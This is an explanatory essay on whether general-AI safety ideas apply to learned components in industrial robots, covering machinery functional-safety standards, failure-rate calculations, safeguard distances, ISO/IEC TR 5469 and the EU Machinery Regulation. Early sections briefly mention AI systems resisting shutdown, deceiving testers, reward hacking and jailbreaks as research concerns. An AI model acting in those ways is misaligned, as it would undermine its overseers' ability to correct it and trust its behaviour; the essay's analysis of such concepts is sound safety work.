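# Do safety concepts developed for general AI apply to machine-learning components in robots?

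## What are the two kinds of system, and what would it mean for a safety concept to transfer?

Industrial robots are programmable machines that move tools or workpieces. For most of their history, engineers wrote every rule that governed their motion. Many robots now also contain learned components, which are parts that each do one limited job and whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. Examples include a neural network that finds people in a camera image and a policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) that picks where a gripper should close.

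Two bodies of work, safety engineering and research on general AI, offer ways to keep such a machine from hurting someone. Safety engineering is older. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces its origin to around 1950 and the risks of space flight and some military systems. General AI means a system able to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. Researchers in that field worry about systems that resist shutdown, systems that deceive the people testing them, and reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. It is not obvious that this research applies to a gripper. Answering that question requires knowing where the learned parts sit in a robot, what else "AI" covers, and what would count as a concept transferring.

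### From camera to motor

One example is a robot arm that lifts metal castings out of a bin and sets them on a conveyor, in a cell that workers sometimes enter. Perception software turns the image from a camera above the bin into a list of objects and their positions, including castings, bin walls and perhaps a hand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this list a local model, a record of what surrounds the system at that moment. They distinguish it from the domain model, which describes how things behave over time. For the arm, the domain model would include how quickly the arm can brake and how a casting swings when the gripper holds it by one end.

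Planning software uses both models to choose a casting, a grasp and a path that clears the bin walls. Control software converts the path into motor commands many times a second and corrects for any difference between the arm's intended position and the position measured by its joint sensors.

A safety controller sits beside this chain and has its own sensors, such as a light curtain across the entrance to the cell. When a worker breaks the beam, the controller stops the arm, whatever command the planner has sent. It may also keep the arm within fixed position and speed limits. Bloomfield and Rushby write of "virtual cages" and think engineers can protect many robots this way with no learned part in the protective system.

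Learned components can sit anywhere in the chain from image to motor command. They are most common in perception but are also used in grasp selection, and in a legged robot a learned balance policy may handle much of the control stage. Conventional practice keeps learned components out of the safety controller.

The position of a learned component matters because its errors affect the stages that follow it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and alternated between the two before settling on bicycle, then unknown, then bicycle again with 1.2 seconds left. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established a trajectory for her, and the later stages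 lacked reliable input. A check on the planned motion would not have helped if it relied on the same faulty local model. The light curtain avoids this problem only because it works without identifying what broke the beam.

### A component, a general-purpose model and general AI

General-purpose models, such as large language models, already exist and fall between learned components and general AI. They perform many tasks, and developers can adapt them to more with relatively little effort. Like learned components, they may be neural networks, but a learned component such as a person detector has one task, and its designers can write down what a correct output looks like.

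A single-purpose system can also be derived from a general-purpose one. McDermid and colleagues describe three routes by which AI reaches its users. Developers may derive a specific-purpose system from a general-purpose model, they may build one by older means, such as training a neural network for the task alone, or people may use the general-purpose model directly. They say that how safety work on the original model feeds into safety work on the application matters only for derived systems. On that account, a grasping network trained from scratch on grasping data has no original model whose assessment anyone could consult. This seems right about the assessments that model developers publish, but the concepts behind them might still be useful, since an idea about how training goes wrong might hold for both small and large networks.

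Researchers wrote most of the theory about general AI when it still seemed remote. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, described it as "well out of reach", and a June 2025 revision of Bloomfield and Rushby's report still referred to "hypothetical future developments". Researchers now dispute whether it is still hypothetical. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, that by reasonable standards it does. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that the known mechanism by which language models generate text explains their behaviour, with no need to infer understanding. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objected that the claim depends on redefining "AGI", which first meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range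 of environments.

Executives have been less cautious. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold. It also reports Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with neutral test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, so the result depends heavily on how the model is tested.

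Nearly all of this concerns work at a desk. One Useful Thing's essay *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls a new model from the developer Anthropic "almost" AGI, but its definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer and explicitly excludes the physical world. In November 2026 Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reply that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

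A machine builder can no longer dismiss a safety concept merely because it was developed for an imaginary system, since some of what its inventors imagined may now exist. But the grasping network in the bin-picking cell is no more general than it was in 2021, and each concept still has to be shown to apply to it.

### Hazards in context, capabilities out of it

Safety engineers begin with the hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate or a robot arm moving fast while a person is within reach. Bloomfield and Rushby reserve the word for circumstances whose risk is unacceptable, but the looser sense is more useful at the start of an analysis, before anyone has estimated the risk. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its frequency. Assurance is the process of justifying a claim that a system will not do certain harmful things, or will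 do them only very rarely, where "rarely" is a number such as once in a million demands. Making a person detector more reliable is useful, but a team has not provided assurance until it can defend a bound on how often the detector fails.

McDermid and colleagues call safety work of this kind, which assesses a system in its context of use, "downstream". The analyst reasons about causes. A fault tree starts from the hazard, here the arm striking a worker, and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it, such as the detector outputting no person while the light curtain is stuck in its "clear" state. A failure modes and effects analysis works up from each part's known failures to their consequences. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the analyst applies guidewords such as "omission" or "too much" to each function and considers what would follow.

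The remedies are mostly architectural. Designers add redundancy and diversity so that no single failure produces the hazard, then look for shared causes, such as a power loss or a flood, that could defeat several protections at once. In recent years analysts have also begun to ask whether the system is safe when every part works as intended. For learned components, this question may be more important than the one about failures, because a detector can meet its specified accuracy and still miss a worker who is crouching.

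McDermid and colleagues call safety work on the models themselves "upstream", and this work starts from capability. Developers ask whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyber-attack, and whether it could evade human control. They run benchmarks, employ red teams (experts who try to provoke bad behaviour), refine the model and test again. McDermid and colleagues knew of no proposed underlying science for this work, and suggested "capability evaluation" and "evolutionary thinking" as candidates. They found little about actual applications in the developers' frameworks, which they thought unsurprising for such a general technology.

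Downstream targets may allow no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, whereas in the evaluations McDermid and colleagues considered, attempts to get round a model's restrictions succeeded tens of percent of the time. They comment that even this rate might be tolerable or intolerable depending on the use, which the upstream frameworks mostly do not specify.

Their example is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or in a factory. In the care home it may need close contact with frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can exert on contact and concentrate on the integrity of the control software. In the factory the people at risk are likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important measure may well be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before work starts and re-enable it from a safe distance. Because the robot is the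 same in both places, a test of its capabilities would give the same result, and engineers could not use that result to decide which of these measures to install.

Downstream practice does include some context-free assessment. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a "safety element out of context", a part whose final use they do not yet know. One of the three authors advised on such an analysis of an electric motor for vehicles. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back, and covering every arrangement proved harder than analysing one actual design. A model with an open-ended list of uses will be even harder to assess this way, but its developers have little choice because they do not know where it will be used.

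Bloomfield and Rushby make a different distinction, based on which part of the system is trusted. From what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the learned part deserve trust through careful training and examination. They regard these as ends of a spectrum, partly because a protective system that has to recognise people may need learned perception of its own.

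### How wide is "safety"?

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that dependability engineers treat safety as one property within a larger set, whereas AI researchers tend to use the word for everything they want from a system. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning spread. It starts from the safety science definition, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word has since expanded to cover other kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as damage to emotional wellbeing.

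Some people find this wider use of "safety" unhelpful. Fearnley and Habli quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI summit that its declaration covered "pretty much all values under the sun". They also cite a concern that loose usage lets developers present ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety. But the wider meaning requires developers to state which harms they mean, and it draws attention to harms that older machines could hardly cause. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress.

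The dispute hardly matters for the bin-picking arm, because its hazards are crushing and impact. It matters more for the care-home humanoid. The baseline includes severe psychological injury, but probably not the distress of a resident whom the robot merely upsets every morning. The narrow sense is still better for judging whether a concept transfers, because almost any concept will seem to apply to a robot if we can freely widen what counts as harm.

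### When a concept transfers

Williams and Yampolskiy argue that some present-day failures closely resemble those that general AI could show, so ideas such as reward hacking are useful in analysing ordinary applications even when there is no existential threat. They add that the harm depends on the larger system the program is part of. A program that exploits a bug in its simulator is amusing in a laboratory, but the same kind of bug would be dangerous in an industrial control system.

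Even when a general AI safety concept resembles a problem in a robot, most of the work of applying it still has to be done. McDermid and colleagues compare reward hacking and distributional shift (a difference between the data a component was trained on and what it meets in use) to the physics of failure, meaning the general ways failures come about rather than particular failures. Someone has to turn these concepts into specific questions about a system. For a self-driving car taken from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether matching signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that detection distances still hold. They call this translation a research issue and describe their own terms for it as speculative.

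A concept transfers to a learned component, then, if three things are true:

1. The failure that the concept names can occur in the component.
2. The method that comes with the concept yields evidence about that failure.
3. That evidence, or the way of getting it, adds something that existing methods lack.

The concept of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model past its restrictions, does not meet the first requirement for a person detector, because the detector takes no prompts. Robustness is a harder case. Tiny changes to an image can flip a classifier's output, and this can happen to a detector in a factory. But the techniques that guarantee robustness have so far scaled only to relatively simple systems, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, who add that the real goal is accurate perception. A network can be proven to give the same output despite small disturbances and still miss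 the worker.

The requirement that a concept add something is easy to overlook, because a new name can seem like a new idea. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that HAZOP may need extra guidewords for AI, including "is a lie" and "is biased". An analyst who has already asked what happens when a detector's output is wrong, late or absent will learn nothing from "is a lie". "Is biased" might add something if it leads the analyst to check whether most of the people the detector misses are in wheelchairs.

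## How does industrial robotics show that a machine is safe enough?

Engineers show that an industrial robot is safe enough by estimating the risk of each hazard, deciding how reliable the protection against it has to be, and showing that the protection they built is that reliable. No one can show that a robot will never hurt anybody. International standards set out the procedure. ISO 12100 covers risk assessment for machinery in general, ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of control systems, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots.

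*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a guide for the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), explains the procedure. Its main example is a paper-cutting guillotine, but the steps are the same for a robot arm that picks castings out of a bin.

### From hazards to a required level

The designer first defines the machine's limits: the space it moves in, its service life, its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker bypassing a safeguard to save time. The designer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life. Teaching, cleaning and clearing jams need particular attention because they bring people close to the arm. In the bin-picking cell, the list might include a blow from the moving arm, a hand crushed against the bin wall and a casting that slips from the gripper.

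The designer estimates each risk as if the machine had no protection. If the risk is too high, the designer preferably removes the hazard by changing the design. Safeguards are the next choice, and warnings and instructions are acceptable on their own only in exceptional cases. On the guillotine, the stationary blade could cut an operator's hand, so the designers link it mechanically to the bar that clamps the paper. The bar covers the blade whenever both are raised, so this hazard needs no control system. The hazard from the moving blade cannot be designed out this way, because the machine has to cut and the operator has to line up the stack by hand.

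Hazards that remain after this need safety functions, and each function has to suit its hazard. For example, protecting people from a casting that flies out of the gripper requires a fence, because a light curtain cannot stop the casting.

ISO 13849-1 includes a risk graph, a decision tree that turns three judgements into a required performance level (PL) from a to e. The designer judges whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person could avoid the harm. In the bin-picking cell, a blow from the arm could kill, and the arm moves too fast to dodge. Suppose a worker goes in twice an hour for a minute at a time. Exposure counts as frequent if it exceeds one visit every 15 minutes or a twentieth of the operating time, so this worker's exposure is rare. Together, these judgements give PL d. The guillotine's safety functions need PL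 e because its operator's hands are constantly near the blade.

The graph is crude. If a worker enters every 14 minutes instead of every 16, the requirement rises from d to e, which cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten. But engineers can use the graph before they have any accident statistics, and another engineer can check each of the three answers.

The designer then writes down what each safety function must do. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what this specification must now contain, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function is active, what happens if power fails and the conditions for a restart. For example, when anything breaks the light curtain in automatic mode, the arm must stop within 0.3 seconds and stay still until someone outside the cell presses the reset button.

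### From components to a failure rate

In a safety function, a signal passes from a sensor through logic to an actuator. Four properties of this hardware determine how often the function fails dangerously, meaning it does not work when someone needs it.

The category describes the structure. Category B is a basic single channel, and category 1 is a single channel built from well-tried components. Category 2 adds automatic testing, normally at least 100 times as often as the function is needed. In category 3, a single fault does not disable the function, which in practice means two channels. In category 4, the function must also keep working when undetected faults build up.

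Mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) is the average time before one channel fails dangerously. Contactors, the heavy-duty switches that cut power to motors, wear out with each switching operation, so the calculation starts from B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of them have failed dangerously. The formula is MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year). A contactor with a B10D of one million that switches 80,000 times a year has an MTTFD of 125 years, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

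Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the fraction of dangerous failures that the system detects. Category 2 needs at least 60%, and category 4 needs 99%.

The last property is resistance to common-cause failure (CCF), the loss of both channels to a single event. Engineers award points for measures such as separate wiring and different technologies in the two channels, and the design needs at least 65 points. Common causes limit the benefit of redundancy. If a tenth of the dangerous failures in the contactor above come from causes that also disable the second contactor, the pair will still fail about 9 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, however good the diagnostics are, so adding the second contactor cuts the dangerous failure rate by a factor of ten at most.

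Together these properties determine the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD). The 2023 edition uses the name PFH for the same calculation. PL d covers rates from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and PL e requires a rate below 10⁻⁷. IEC 62061, a parallel standard, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead, and its SIL 3 corresponds to PL e.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a complete calculation that Siemens published for an emergency stop. The detection subsystem is the button, the evaluation subsystem is a safety controller with its input and output modules, and the reaction subsystem is two contactors that cut the power.

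| Subsystem | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

A dangerous failure in any subsystem disables the stop, so the subsystems' dangerous failure rates add up. The ISO total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is well inside PL e. That is one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years of continuous running, or about one a year in a fleet of 15,500 machines.

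For the same hardware, IEC 62061 gives a reaction figure five times as high as the other standard's and a detection figure less than a seventh as high. The reaction calculation assumes a conservative 10% share of common-cause failures. The figures are therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, though that may be enough for a scale of five levels.

The total also depends on how the designer defines the function. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a guard door that stops five drives, only two of which can hurt a person standing at the door. If the function is "stop all five drives", the designer has to add up all five failure rates, and the total may miss its target. Hauke and colleagues recommend counting only the two dangerous drives and letting the other three stop without a safety claim. This seems legitimate because those three can't hurt the person at the door,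 but it makes the total depend on an analyst's judgement about where people stand.

### What ISO 10218 changed for robots

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d with category 3 for a robot's safety-related control functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition largely abandons this blanket rule. ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot cells, now sets a default level for each safety function. The default is PL d for both the protective stop that a light curtain triggers and the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of no more than 250 mm/s. An emergency stop needs only PL c because it is a backup that helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button.

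Designers can depart from a default level if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing these levels as informative, while the component maker IDEC lists an annex of performance requirements for safety functions as normative, which would make it binding.

Under the new edition of the standard, a designer who can reach PL d with one well-tested channel no longer has to add a second just because the machine is a robot. A functional-safety engineer writing in ELE Times welcomed the end of compulsory redundancy and called the old rule offensive "on several levels". The new edition also creates a class of weak robots, defined by their mass, force and speed, whose safety functions usually need only PL b. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard in the EU have been presumed to meet the legal safety requirements it covers.

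### Stopping before the worker arrives

Engineers sort stops into stop categories, which are unrelated to the hardware categories above. In stop category 0, the controller removes power at once, as the Siemens contactors do. In stop category 1, the motors brake the machine before losing power. In stop category 2, they brake it and then hold it still under power while the controller checks that it stays still. Cutting the power works for a machine that stays put without it, but a walking robot does not stay put.

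A reliable stop still fails to protect a worker who reaches the arm before it has stopped. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between the protective device and the hazard. Its older formula, which Ding and colleagues use, is:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C is how far someone can reach through the device before it detects them. The current edition splits up the last term. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the formula is now:

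S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

DDS is the greatest distance that a person can reach over, under or through the detection zone. Z covers effects such as measurement error and worn brakes. Pilz adds that engineers who measure T should take the highest of ten readings.

Suppose the bin-picking arm stops 0.3 seconds after someone breaks a light curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide. For a curtain this fine, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. At the standard hand speed of 2,000 mm/s, the distance is 2,000 × 0.3 + 128 = 728 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, which gives 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 mm. The current formula treats the 128 mm as the reaching distance, provided that nobody can reach further over or under the curtain, and adds Z to the total.

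Camera systems need more room. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) considers a robot with a sensor above it and the same response time of 0.3 seconds. If the smallest object the sensor can detect is 55 mm across, a forearm could enter the zone before detection, and the required distance is 480 + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 mm. If the smallest detectable object is 70 mm across, a whole arm could get through, and the distance grows to 1,450 mm. This 15 mm difference in detectable size adds about as much distance as doubling the response time would.

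The size of the zone affects safety as well as cost. In tests by DGUV's research institute, some operators kept well clear of the zone, while others were willing to trigger it if this did not slow them down much. An oversized zone interrupts work more often, which gives people a reason to bypass it. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise such reasons.

### Working next to a moving arm

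A fence or a light curtain keeps people and robots apart, but some tasks require them to share a space. Before the 2025 revision, the standards described four modes that allow this. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still and is monitored while a person is in the shared space. In hand guiding, the person moves the arm directly. The other two modes let the robot keep working on its own.

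Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance between the robot and a person for the robot to stop before contact. The robot may be moving towards the person, so the formula for this distance needs an extra term for how far the robot travels before it stops. Pilz gives this term as SM = v₀ × T − (d/2) × tm² + (a/2) × t², where v₀ is the robot's starting speed, d its deceleration, tm the braking time, a any acceleration before it starts to brake and t the response time of the safety controls.

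An arm moving at a constant 1,000 mm/s and braking at 5,000 mm/s² takes 0.2 seconds to brake. With a control response of 0.1 seconds, T is 0.3 seconds. In that time a walking person covers 480 mm and the arm covers 200 mm, for a total of 680 mm before the allowances for reach and measurement error. At 250 mm/s the arm brakes in 0.05 seconds, and the total falls to 271 mm. A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working at a distance where it would otherwise have to stop.

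Power and force limiting lets a robot touch a person but keeps the contact below the threshold of injury. IBF Solutions distinguishes transient contact, where the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps the body part. Force limits usually matter for broad surfaces such as the robot's arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges on the tool or workpiece.

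The 2025 edition treats the monitored standstill as a safety function and keeps the other three as capabilities for collaborative applications. ISO (2025) explains in its introduction that it dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. For example, an arm that passes its force tests with a padded gripper may fail them when it carries a casting with a sharp rim. McDermid and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their humanoid.

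A learned component can therefore affect safety even if it is not part of the safety function. Suppose engineers measure contact pressure while the gripper holds each casting by its thin end. If a newly trained grasping network starts gripping castings by the thick end, the thin end will point outwards and the measurements will no longer apply. Engineers can restrict the network to grasps they have tested, or test the worst edge it could expose.

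### Failures that the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a contactor that welds shut or a transistor that burns out, so none of the failure rates in the Siemens table includes programming mistakes. Random hardware failures happen at unpredictable times, but across many identical parts they happen at a fairly steady rate, which manufacturers can estimate from tests and field data.

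Systematic failures come from mistakes in specifying, building or modifying the system. If an engineer forgets that the arm also moves in teaching mode, every copy of the cell has the same flaw from its first day, and the flaw causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Redundancy helps little, because two controllers running the same faulty program will fail in the same way.

Systematic failures involve no wear to measure, so the standard controls them by setting rules for how people work. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition requires a functional safety plan, which sets out how the team will guard against mistakes in specification, implementation and modification. Software development follows the V-model, in which the team turns the specification into a system design, then into modules and code. The team then tests the modules, their integration and finally the whole function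 against the corresponding documents. The requirements become stricter as the performance level rises.

A PL e rating therefore combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a record of careful development for the software. The standard does not convert that record into failures per hour. The argument is that careful people, working on a problem small enough to understand, will leave few dangerous mistakes. This is plausible for the program behind a light curtain, which has so few inputs that a reviewer can check what it does with each combination.

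### Assumptions that a learned component breaks

Suppose the team replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that detects people. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so a missed worker is a systematic failure, and every copy of the network would miss that worker in that image. But the images vary from moment to moment, which makes the misses look random, and an engineer might mistake them for random failures like those caused by worn contacts.

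If the network misses one entering worker in a million and workers enter twice an hour, it fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. This is about 270 times the total for the Siemens chain, and it falls within PL c when the cell needs PL d. The greater difficulty is that the miss rate depends on the mix of workers, clothing and light, so a new uniform could change it. A second camera running the same network would miss many of the same workers, so the 10% common-cause share in the Siemens calculation could be far too low.

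The remaining option is to treat the network as software and control its mistakes through rigorous development. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the EU's Machinery Regulation do address AI. The ordinary software requirements depend on three assumptions that don't hold for the network.

The first is a complete specification. "Anything that breaks the beam" covers every case, and engineers can test the curtain's detection capability with a test piece of known size. They can't test "any person in the cell" this way, because no test piece can represent a worker who is crouching, carrying a box or half hidden behind the bin. The team trains a network because it can't write down exactly which patterns of pixels mean "person". The training images then serve as part of the specification, which leaves gaps for situations that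 nobody photographed.

Review also depends on a design that people can inspect. An engineer can trace a line of the light curtain program back to the requirement it fulfils and notice if a requirement has no code. A network consists of numerical weights, often millions of them, and there may be no identifiable group of weights that corresponds to "crouching worker". A reviewer can usefully inspect the training data, the training program and the test results, but none of these is the design that determines what happens when something new appears in the camera image.

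Finally, engineers assume they can work out a machine's behaviour from its design, which lets them test a few cases and infer the rest. A light curtain that responds to a 30 mm rod will respond to a leg, because both block the beam. Engineers have no comparable reason to expect that a network that has correctly detected 10,000 workers will detect the next one. Updates raise the same problem. When engineers correct one line of a conventional program, they can usually work out which functions the change affects and retest those. When they retrain a network on pictures of crouching workers, almost every weight may change, and the network may start to miss standing people it used to detect.

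## Do standards and law let a learned component perform a safety function?

European law allows a learned component to perform a safety function, but in some cases an independent body must assess it first. The standards this body would use for the assessment are unfinished. A team that replaces its light curtain with a camera and a person-detecting network therefore has a legal route to the market but few fixed criteria to meet.

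### Three uses of AI around a safety function

The main guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469. It describes risk factors and methods but sets no requirements for products to meet. When it came out, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade its use, according to ISO/IEC.

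TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. AI can carry out the safety function itself, as when a network monitors the cell and triggers the stop. A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, as the light curtain does when a network chooses the arm's grasps. Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function, for example by having a language model draft the safety controller's program. In that case no AI runs in the finished machine, but a mistake in the draft may remain in the program.

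Within these uses, ISO/IEC grade each application by how much influence the AI has on safety. The examples here come from the bin-picking cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make those decisions | A diagnostic that tells a technician the camera lens is dirty |
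| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the stop logic |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | A tool that writes the lens diagnostic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner that changes how often the arm needs stopping |
| D | Outside the safety function, and cannot affect it | A casting counter on a separate computer |

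TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes, according to whether engineers can show that it has the properties a safety function needs. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not enough on their own, but engineers can identify other methods to supplement them. In Class III, nobody knows of suitable methods.

Learned models can belong to different classes. If the science behind a relationship is well understood, a model of it can be transparent and reasonably complete. For example, a fitted curve that predicts the arm's stopping distance from its speed and load might reach Class I, because engineers can check it against known physics. They have no comparable theory for detecting people in images. For technology that cannot comply with existing standards directly, TR 5469 divides the creation of an AI system into three stages. Engineers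 then choose properties and acceptance criteria for each stage case by case, so two competent teams could set different criteria for the same detector.

### A detector, a planner and a predictor

A person detector that triggers the stop is at level A1, and a neural network for this job is in Class II at best. Whether it qualifies for Class II depends on how narrow the task is. A team might find adequate methods for detecting workers in orange overalls at one well-lit doorway. If the network has to detect any person anywhere in a shared hall, Class III is the more accurate label until the team can show otherwise.

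Level D requires control of the AI's behaviour as well as segregation, so a grasp planner behind a safety controller belongs at level C unless the team can rule out effects such as a change in how often the arm needs stopping. The controller stops the arm whatever the planner commands, but a planner on its own computer can still cause such a change. This matters for a category 2 controller, which normally needs at least 100 self-tests per demand. Suppose the controller tests its position limit once a minute and the designer expected the arm to reach that limit once every two hours, which gives 120 tests per demand. If a retrained planner drives the arm into the limit every ten minutes, there are only ten. The grasping network that turned a casting's thin end outwards also belongs at level C.

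A maintenance predictor is the hardest of the three to place because its level depends on how the factory uses its output, so the same code can be at different levels. If it predicts when the gripper's padding will look shabby, it is at level D. It could also predict wear in the contactors that cut the arm's power. The contactor in the earlier calculation reaches its B10D after 12.5 years, by which time a tenth of such contactors will have failed dangerously. If technicians always replace contactors by then, and earlier if the predictor warns of wear, the predictor only adds protection and is at level C. If the factory drops the fixed date and waits for a warning, the predictor becomes a diagnostic on which the safety function depends, and it is at level A2.

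### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the joint working group writing it has two parent committees, one for AI and one for functional safety. The specification keeps the report's three uses and also covers how security threats could affect the safety of an AI system.

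Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains the examples, reached stage 30.60 on 11 April 2026. This means the comment period on a committee draft has closed, but the text needs further approval before publication. Part 1 matters most for a machine builder because it contains the requirements, and an assessor can check a product against requirements but not against examples. However, a technical specification has less standing than a full international standard, and following it would not by itself create a legal presumption that the machine is safe.

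### What the car industry adds

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough for the situation. A detector that misses a crouching worker has this kind of insufficiency, unlike a contactor that welds shut, which has broken.

Engineers following ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet floor, that turn an insufficiency into a hazard. They classify scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They change the design, or restrict its use, to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably rare, and test to find unknown ones. For the bin-picking cell, this could mean adding a lamp, banning reflective overalls or lowering the arm's speed when the image is poor. ISO 13849-1 has no comparable procedure, because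 it assumes that a protective device working as specified will detect what it should.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this thinking and the car industry's functional safety rules to AI. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, the selection and management of training data, the argument that the system is safe enough, and monitoring after release. The material on training data is particularly useful for a learned detector.

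Neither document applies to machinery. A robot maker could borrow their methods, but there is little public evidence that robot makers use either one. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, gets a presumption of conformity. Following these standards is voluntary, and a manufacturer can use another technical solution if its technical file demonstrates compliance. A manufacturer who borrows from ISO 21448 gets no presumption of conformity for doing so and has to make the full case for compliance.

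### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component if a company sells it separately, so a firm that sells only the person-detecting network has a manufacturer's duties.

Manufacturers of most machinery assess their own products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories with a higher risk factor, for which an independent organisation called a notified body must take part in the assessment. These include vehicle servicing lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. Two of the six categories concern machine learning. One is safety components that use machine learning to carry out a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the other is machinery with such a system built in. If a robot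 maker buys a detector that has already passed third-party assessment, the robot does not need its own third-party assessment merely because it contains the detector.

The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory. Most deployed networks stop learning before they ship, because their developers fix the weights after training. The Machinery Regulation has no explicit technical definition that would settle whether the phrase also covers these networks.

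### Does a frozen network evolve?

The narrow reading is that a network with fixed weights no longer evolves. Recital 55, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the regulation, supports this reading by excluding software "incapable of learning or evolving" from third-party assessment. The regulation's safety requirements, as quoted by IBF Solutions, also make the manufacturer consider hazards that might arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests behaviour that changes after sale. And because the category is already limited to components that use machine learning, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing if it covered every trained network.

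Intertek (2025) prefers a broad reading that includes pre-trained classifiers and policies frozen after reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It argues that the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from how a system acquired its behaviour, whether or not it is still learning. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it stands to gain if more products need them.

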